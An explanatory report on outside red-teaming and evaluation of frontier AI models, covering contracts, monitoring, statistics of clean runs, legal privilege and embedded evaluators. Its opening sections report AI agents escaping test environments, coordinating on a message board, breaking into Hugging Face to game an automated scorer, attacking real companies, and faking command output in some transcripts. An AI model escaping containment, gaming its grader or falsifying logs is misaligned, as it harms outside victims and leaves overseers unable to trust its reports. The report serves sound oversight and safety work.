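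The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a specified flaw in a program. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from that group. From July 11, agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and credentials. They then gained full control of a research cluster on OpenAI's own network.

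A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate. By then, Hugging Face had disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

OpenAI could have acted much earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), it missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Agents left their first message in May, during training, and later that month an OpenAI team saw the messages and the forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents used the package service so heavily that it crashed. Security staff rebuilt the service and closed some gaps, but those leading the response did not understand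 what the agents had been doing. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations, and by July 8 the agents were back on the internet with a new message board.

### What the outside investigators added

OpenAI asked two members of METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers six days of unpaid work at OpenAI's offices. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

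Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke into Hugging Face to learn how the automated scorer worked. An early account by Fortune (2026) had said that the agents were searching the company's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test, but according to Wijk and colleagues they could already produce the flags. The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI says that its version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in was unnecessary.

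Most of the agents were stuck on impossible tasks and were trying to fool the scorer, so removing such tasks or rewarding agents for reporting them probably matters more than protecting the answers better. That protection might have been enough if the agents had been stealing answers.

The investigators also found that agents faked the output of some commands in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases they saw were small experiments, but a client can't rely fully on logs that the agent can alter. The contractor should also record the agent's actions from outside the environment.

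OpenAI limited the investigation to events from July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how good OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were, and how well OpenAI had investigated the attack. The account of what OpenAI's staff saw in May is therefore OpenAI's own. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although Wijk and colleagues say they noted any important removals.

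Another weakness was that the investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they left much of it to GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them.

A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent inquiry on such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets when it investigates air crashes. METR has also asked for more. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to trace misbehaviour back to training and judge whether the developer's fixes would work, which could take weeks or months.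 Anthropic's agreement with METR about the Irregular incidents goes further than OpenAI's did. It runs for eight weeks at first, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets Anthropic's staff share confidential information.

### The dispute over responsibility

Lahav blames human error and time pressure at Irregular. He told the Bloomberg event that the configuration was at fault and that the models had not subverted any safeguards. He also said the fix was straightforward and took less than a day, but that can only refer to the time after somebody found the problem. The open connection went unnoticed for about six months, from the earliest known incident in January until Anthropic discovered it in late July.

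Irregular says that the disclosures all concern the same underlying issue and are "not materially separate incidents". It also says that the issue came from a single evaluation scenario. A common cause is plausible, but a single scenario is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each incident took place in a different exercise. The two accounts would fit if Irregular meant only the attacks on the company with the borrowed name.

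Irregular has also not said how many incidents there were, which critics see as the main fault in its account. When Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked whether other clients had the same problem, a spokesperson declined to give further details because the investigation was still under way. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, but this reveals very little without the number of simulations. A firm that had run 100,000 could have had nine incidents and still make that claim. Irregular may have good reasons for silence, such as confidentiality clauses or the privacy of victims, but a total would not identify anybody.

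Others put more weight on what the models did. Irregular does not believe that the attacks on the misnamed company reveal anything notable about any particular model, because the site was easy to break into. This is a fair point about the models' skill but is less convincing about their behaviour, because they differed considerably in how they responded to evidence that their targets were real. Irregular's spokesperson also told Martin that the incidents involved no sophisticated cyber action, whereas Anthropic says that Mythos 5 went to "extensive lengths" to publish its package. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised during that effort that this was no longer an exercise.

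Both explanations can be right. None of the Irregular incidents would have happened on a properly sealed network, so the contractor's error was a necessary cause. But a developer that fixes only the network still has a model that attacks outsiders when it can reach them, and the next open connection may be at a customer's office. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about the Hugging Face attack, calling it as much a failure of alignment as of security, CyberScoop reports. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the outside investigators in a personal capacity, describes the attack as "a major warning shot".

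### What the contract should settle

After these incidents, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on scope with outside testers, including the rules for isolation, monitoring, stop conditions and notification. Anthropic has set requirements that contractors must meet before they run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. A client with less influence over its contractor has to get the same protection from the contract.

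It should name one person to confirm that the environment is sealed, preferably not the person who built it. The misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular shows how each side can assume the other has checked. The check should start from every machine the agent could reach, including its targets, and the contractor should repeat it after any change. Any service that crosses the boundary needs its own attack test, since OpenAI's agents escaped through a tool for installing software. For the retailer's refund agent, the equivalent is a dummy payment system that someone has tried and failed to move real money through.

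Someone also has to watch the runs live. Both Anthropic and Irregular could have caught the problem earlier this way. Live monitoring is difficult because an agent in a hacking test routinely does suspicious things, and Irregular says that most existing tools flag its legitimate actions too. Incidents also tended to come late, after hundreds of turns. Reading the model's reasoning can mislead a monitor, as Anthropic found when it tested one on the Mythos 5 transcript. In a sealed test, it is simpler to watch the edge of the network and treat any connection to a public address as a reason to stop. Anthropic now has monitors that halt a run when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet.

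The contract should let either side stop a run without the other's consent. Stopping a test for a false alarm delays the work by a few hours, which does far less harm than a break-in at an outside company. Under OpenAI's new rule for its most severe alerts, on-call staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The contract should be equally careful about restarts, and require a written explanation of what the agent did and how it got out before testing resumes. In July, OpenAI's staff resumed testing after repairing the damage they knew about, before anyone in charge understood the cause.

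The contract should specify in advance who will tell outsiders that a test has affected them, and how soon, because victims can't change stolen passwords until they know about the break-in. Anthropic contacted the affected organisations three days after identifying them. It could reach only two at first, and neither had noticed the intrusion. AISI contained its own July incident within about an hour of detecting it, but did not tell OpenAI until six days later that one of OpenAI's models was involved.

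A contractor with several clients has a further conflict. Irregular waited to publish its account until its clients had made their own statements, out of respect for their processes. That may be reasonable for a public report, but a client's preference should never delay a warning to a victim or to another client whose models used the same environment. The contract should rule out such delays, and its confidentiality clauses should allow these warnings. It should also require the parties to preserve evidence for the victim and then delete any data the agent took. The parties could also offer the victim help, as OpenAI did when it gave Hugging Face special access to its models so that Hugging Face could improve its defences.

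Liability is the least settled of these questions. In early August, Martin asked Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta whether any victims were considering legal action and whether police had contacted them about possible computer misuse offences. None of them answered. Laws against hacking generally require that a person knew the access was unauthorised, which would be hard to prove if the engineer thought the network was sealed. A victim might have a better chance arguing that the contractor or the developer had been careless.

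The client and contractor can agree how to share the cost, but they can't limit what a victim may claim, because the victim never signed the contract. Suppose an agent does £400,000 of damage to an outside company, and the contract caps the contractor's liability at its fee of £60,000. If that company recovers the whole sum from the client, the client can recover only £60,000 from the contractor.

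It seems fairest for each side to pay for the failures it controls. In the Anthropic cases, the network was mainly Irregular's responsibility, while Anthropic supplied the inaccurate prompt and the exit command that failed. The two sides could still disagree about who is responsible for the model's own conduct, which the developer shaped and the contractor could not inspect beforehand. Before signing, both should ask their insurers whether their policies cover damage that an AI agent causes without anyone directing it to.

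### Should agents under test have internet access?

A sealed network would have prevented the Irregular incidents, but Irregular still argues for internet access in some tests because a model cut off from the internet may look less dangerous than it would be in a criminal's hands. If a developer then releases the model with weak safeguards, it could harm many more people than a test that goes wrong. AISI takes a similar view.

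AISI's July runs are also the best evidence against giving agents internet access during tests, because agents attacked outsiders even though the connection was intentional. Internet access also makes it easier for agents to look up solutions. Monitoring becomes harder too, because a connection to a public address is no longer a sign that something has gone wrong, so somebody has to judge what the agent is doing there.

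A contractor could use a network that is neither sealed nor fully open, by providing local copies of common tools and websites, or by allowing downloads from a short list of addresses while blocking everything that sends data out or creates an account. Either option would give agents much of the freedom to find their own tools that AISI wanted. Neither would allow a realistic test of an attack that depends on deceiving people online, but testing that deception requires consenting participants anyway. However, OpenAI's package service was also a restricted connection, so the restrictions need testing against a model at least as capable as the one under test.

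Nobody seems to know how much realism a test loses without the internet. A contractor could estimate this by giving the same tasks to an older, well-understood model with full internet access, with only local copies, and with neither. If the scores hardly differed, there would be little reason to accept the risk of internet access. If they differed a lot, the client could treat the result of a sealed test as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

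Until there is evidence of that kind, a sealed network should be the default, and a client that wants an exception should explain which decision depends on it. Testing whether a model can find a flaw in a given program seldom requires internet access. Testing a whole attack campaign against a company may require it, in which case a person should watch throughout. Irregular has promised a white paper on best practice for containment and internet access, and OpenAI has said it will take part. Both companies have relevant experience, but they also benefit from rules they can easily meet, so potential victims should have a say in those rules too.

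## What does a finished engagement prove, and who can check it?

At the end of an engagement, the client often has to interpret hundreds or thousands of runs in which nothing went wrong. How much these runs prove depends on how rare the failure might be, how many runs there were, and how closely the tests resembled real use. People outside the company have more difficulty judging the results because they usually can't see the runs.

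### How many clean runs are enough?

If an agent attacks an outside system once in every 10,000 runs on average, and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs include no attack is (1 − 1/10,000)^n, which is about 74% for 3,000 runs. A contractor who made 3,000 runs would have only a 26% chance of seeing an attack, and would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance.

Clients usually need to calculate in the other direction, from the number of clean runs, n, to the highest failure rate that could plausibly have produced them. By convention, this is the 95% upper bound, the rate p at which n runs would have only a 5% chance of all being clean, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, the solution is very close to 3/n. After 3,000 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. If all 300 runs planned for one of the retailer's overreach situations are clean, the true rate for that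 situation could still be as high as 1%.

After models attacked real organisations during its tests, Irregular said such incidents had occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, about three out of four batches of 3,000 simulations would contain no incident. A client could therefore easily have received a clean result even though the test environment had an open route to the internet.

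The figure is also a poor guide to what a model does once it has found a real target. The six runs with incidents that Anthropic first found in its own records made up about 1 in 23,500 runs, but Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company with the borrowed name in about 69% of replays. The 69% matters much more to a customer whose agent will meet something similar every week.

### Why the true rate could be higher

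Runs are seldom fully independent. Runs of the same scenario share a prompt, a simulated network and whatever mistakes the designer made, so they tend to turn out alike. Suppose a contractor runs 30 scenarios 100 times each. If ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, from 0 (no more alike than runs of different scenarios) to 1 (identical outcomes), the 3,000 runs carry roughly as much information as

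3,000 / (1 + 99ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, that is about 275 runs, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. With ρ = 1, it is only 30 runs, and the bound is about 10%. The formula is a rough guide for rare events, and nobody can estimate ρ from runs that contain no failures. The contractor has to assume a value, and should state it in the report.

The bound also rises if the reviewer or monitoring software misses failures. If they catch only half, 3/n becomes 6/n. If the model behaves better when a task looks like a test, the result is weaker still, by an amount nobody can calculate.

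In misuse testing, the bound applies only to further attacks of the kind tested, and a determined attacker will not pick attacks at random. Suppose a chatbot reveals customer records only when a user uploads a certain type of file and claims to work in the fraud department. Ten thousand scripted attacks might never hit that combination. A person who notices that the chatbot reacts oddly to the file will keep trying variations until one works.

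For human attackers, it is more useful to report how long the testers tried, how skilled they were and what access they had. The result still depends heavily on when they stopped. AISI needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, so a team that worked at the same pace and stopped after five would have truthfully reported that it found none.

### Time, access and changing models

A contractor with 48 to 72 hours cannot reach certainty just by adding runs. If each run lasts ten hours, completing 30,000 in 72 hours would require about 4,200 at once. The total cost would be about $5 million at $168 per run, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy range. Shorter runs would be cheaper, but Irregular's incidents usually came after hundreds of turns, and a short run would end before then.

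Somebody also has to read the results, and at ten minutes each, 3,000 transcripts take one person 500 hours, or more than twelve working weeks. Contractors therefore leave most of the reading to AI models, which are not very reliable at it. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, wrote that the output of his team's analysis agents was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Irregular says it is greatly expanding manual review and has set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment.

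A contractor can make good use of a few human readers by having them check every transcript the software flagged and a random sample of the rest. If they read 300 unflagged transcripts and find no missed failures, the upper bound on the failure rate among unflagged transcripts is 1%, so up to about 30 failures could remain in a set of 3,000. Reading the 300 takes 50 hours, or three days for a small team.

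Access often limits evaluators more than time does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators could use a model only as an ordinary customer would. Few could study its internals or training records.

Contractors also tend to arrive late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version shortly before release could not have caught it. Some of the worst risks may also come from a developer's own use of a model long before its release, or from gaps in the company's monitoring that no test of the model would expose. Apollo does this work and so has an interest in deeper access, but OpenAI's agents did leave their first messages during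 training, which supports its claim about timing.

Testing earlier versions gives contractors more time, and OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints (saved versions of a model still in development) since GPT-4. But the developer may change the model before release, in which case the contractor's report describes a version that no customer will use.

Systems keep changing after release, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer apply. The retailer's report might cover only one model version, one set of tools and a refund limit of £100. If the developer updates the model in January, the October report no longer covers the product. The retailer should therefore keep the contractor's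 successful attacks as tests that its own staff can rerun, and require the developer to give notice of updates.

### What a report can support

A contractor can support some conclusions with a single run and others only with a great deal of work.

| Conclusion in the report | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A customer can trick the agent into paying an undeserved refund | One case that somebody else can reproduce |
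| Two testers failed to trick the agent in 40 hours | A record of their skills, methods and access |
| The agent splits payments in fewer than 1% of these cases | About 300 clean, independent runs and a reliable review |
| The fix works | Failure of the original attack and of new variants on the repaired version |
| The agent is safe | More than any red-team engagement can provide |

TAIRC points out that a failed attack shows only that the testers did not find the failure with the search they used. Safety also depends on future versions and uses that the testers never saw, and on how much harm the client is willing to risk. The head of customer service, rather than the contractor, should make that last judgement. She might reasonably launch an agent with a known fault if the payment software caps the loss, or hold back an agent whose tests found no faults if a single mistake could ruin the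 company.

Majumdar and colleagues say that no amount of testing before deployment can anticipate every problem, so they call for continued monitoring afterwards. TAIRC cites similar guidance from NIST, which considers adversarial testing useful because it blocks some attacks or makes them harder, but says organisations with high-stakes uses should also take other measures.

A clean report is more convincing if there is evidence that the testers would have found a fault. The retailer could get some by hiding ten known faults in the staging copy. If the contractor finds nine, the absence of other findings is mildly reassuring, but if it finds only two, the clean parts of the report provide very little assurance. The planted faults need to be about as hard to find as real ones, which is difficult to arrange, but the client still learns something if the testers miss an easy one.

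### Who pays, and who publishes?

The client normally pays the contractor and sets the scope. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators usually work under confidential, one-off contracts, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Some system cards mention outside testing without naming the testers, so readers can't ask them about it.

A developer that controls publication can mislead the public even if every contractor is honest. Suppose it hires five firms, each with an independent 70% chance of finding a dangerous fault. The chance that at least one misses it is 83% (1 − 0.7^5). If one does, the developer could publish only that firm's clean report without lying, and readers would have no way to know about the other four. Announcing every engagement before it starts would solve much of this problem, because outsiders could then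 ask about missing reports.

The need for repeat business is a subtler pressure. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop accounting fraud, as warnings of what can happen when auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients. AI testing has very few large clients. Their proposed remedies include public disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between a developer and an auditor, and ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

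Developers tend to describe outside testing more modestly. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, presents it as a way to supplement the work of internal teams by confirming safety claims and adding expertise "where appropriate". If developers judge what is appropriate, they can decide against outside testing.

Standards for this work are still at an early stage. Brundage co-founded AVERI, a US non-profit that aims, he writes in *The Launch of AVERI*, to make outside auditing of frontier AI effective and universal. A paper he wrote with Dreksler and others proposes four assurance levels. At the first, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the second, the auditor sees more private information and examines the whole company. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and only at the fourth could an auditor rule out serious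 deception by the company. A typical red-team engagement doesn't fit neatly on this scale because it tests a system rather than the whole company.

Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including the evaluators METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they stand to gain from the proposal. But the argument from other industries holds up well without them. Brundage and colleagues also welcome the creation of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. Governments have begun to work on the subject too. In a best-practice document issued in July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, called third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of AI.

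### Reasons for secrecy

Some secrecy protects the public, because attackers can use a report that explains how to get past a model's safeguards until the developer fixes the flaw. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. Publishing the test questions can also make them unreliable for testing later models.

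These reasons justify withholding details more than withholding conclusions. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues that evaluators should be as open as possible by default, so that readers can judge a test's quality and other evaluators can repeat it where feasible. According to AISI's summary, the piece makes an exception for sensitive material such as weapons data and jailbreak methods. A contractor could still publish the number of attacks, the success rate and what access the testers had.

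Commercial secrets are harder to handle because the details of how a company trained its model may be what an evaluator needs to explain a failure, but competitors would like to know them too. Participants in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gave METR private information about their models and monitoring, then approved which parts it could disclose. METR learned things it could not have learned from a public product, but readers have to trust that the omitted information would not change their understanding of the results.

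Companies also want secrecy because they worry about lawsuits. If a red team finds a fault and somebody later suffers harm from it, the report may show that the company knew about it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

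In the United States, a company may be able to keep a report out of court through attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. In *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke expect privilege to apply if a lawyer directs the testing to advise on legal compliance and the company handles the results carefully. No court had ruled directly on AI red teaming when they wrote. Most courts ask whether the main purpose was legal or commercial, so copying a lawyer into routine product tests will not make them privileged.

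They recommend two separate tracks, based on a case in which the retailer Target investigated a data breach twice, once for business purposes and once, under outside lawyers, for legal advice. The court protected the legal investigation. A company with a refund agent could have its lawyers hire one contractor to check whether the agent illegally discriminates between customers, while its engineers hire another to look for fraud. This costs more, and two teams that can't share findings may both miss a fault that involves both discrimination and fraud.

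Privilege also makes a report much less useful. Eichen and colleagues advise sharing it only with employees who need it, which may exclude engineers who could learn from it. Giving even a summary to a regulator or the public may end the protection and expose related documents, so the company has to choose between using the report to reassure outsiders and keeping it out of court. Privilege also doesn't cover the underlying facts. Opposing lawyers can still question an engineer under oath about whether the agent refuses valid claims, even if she knows only because she read the privileged report.

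The best argument for privilege is that without it, a cautious company might not test at all, or might tell its testers to write nothing down. That danger is real, but outsiders cannot check a privileged report. A company that cites its red teaming in public should therefore expect people to ask for a report it is willing to show them.

### Outside checks in December 2026

Developers and governments have introduced or promised several checks that go beyond ordinary contracts.

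| Check | Who decides that it happens | Main difference from a red-team contract |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's team works inside the company and can publish without approval |
| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | They can examine training and internal monitoring, within agreed limits |
| White House accord | The companies that signed | It is a general promise of outside scrutiny, not an order for particular tests |
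| Illinois audits, from 2028 | The state | The law requires them |
| California's registry of auditors | The state | It concerns the auditors, not a particular model |
| European Commission evaluations, since August 2026 | The Commission | A regulator can examine a model without an invitation |

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer, with access similar to an employee's. They can follow a model through training and ask staff to explain their decisions, whereas a red team usually receives a model and attacks it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September 2026 to bring in embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

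In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, the model's architecture or legally privileged information, so they can't check any red teaming that Anthropic's lawyers commission under privilege.

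Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to them in public without revealing the redacted material. These rights are much stronger than those in the usual contract. To limit leaks and conflicts, METR's team also works apart from colleagues who deal with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Most of Anthropic's evaluators will have weaker rights, at least at first. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish.

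Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Anthropic chooses its evaluators, whereas a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they assess, which fits badly with its choice of Accenture as the first evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued against such ties in an open letter. Accenture is too large to need the evaluation fees, but it has a reason to want Claude to sell. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for access or reporting, and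 no settled way to fund the work.

On 16 November, OpenAI named its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms. Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months, until around March 2027 if they started at once. They will test four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) and can set its own priorities within that run.

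Testing a stated claim has an advantage over an open search for faults, because readers can see what the developer claimed and whether the evidence supports it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes this design, but warns that the work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

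The terms also leave OpenAI with considerable control. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot do so just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list.

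Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks well of the assessors, but concludes that it does not give them the employee-level access Altman promised, which seems right on the published terms. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

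Assessors learn little from access to staff who are afraid to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes their account and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, former colleagues who read about the case may hesitate to answer an assessor's questions. Protecting employees who answer honestly would probably improve an assessment more than a few extra weeks of access.

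The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker than either company's programme. Its signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, promised to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and OpenAI presents its four assessors as part of how it will keep that promise. But the accord is voluntary, whereas an ordinary red-team contract gives both sides terms they can enforce against each other.

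Only governments can make audits mandatory for developers. Illinois will require them from 2028, and how much they add will depend on who selects the auditors and what the auditors may see. California's registry may help clients find out who offers AI audits, but registration doesn't by itself oblige a developer to hire anyone. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation body that could withdraw an auditor's right to practise after poor work.

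The European Commission has the strongest powers of any of these bodies. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92, its AI Office may evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance when the developer's information is not enough. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The experts might use the same attacks as a commercial red team, and some of the organisations working under the Commission's €9 million tender do both kinds of work. But the Commission is the client for these evaluations, so the developer can't narrow the scope or choose a more lenient firm.
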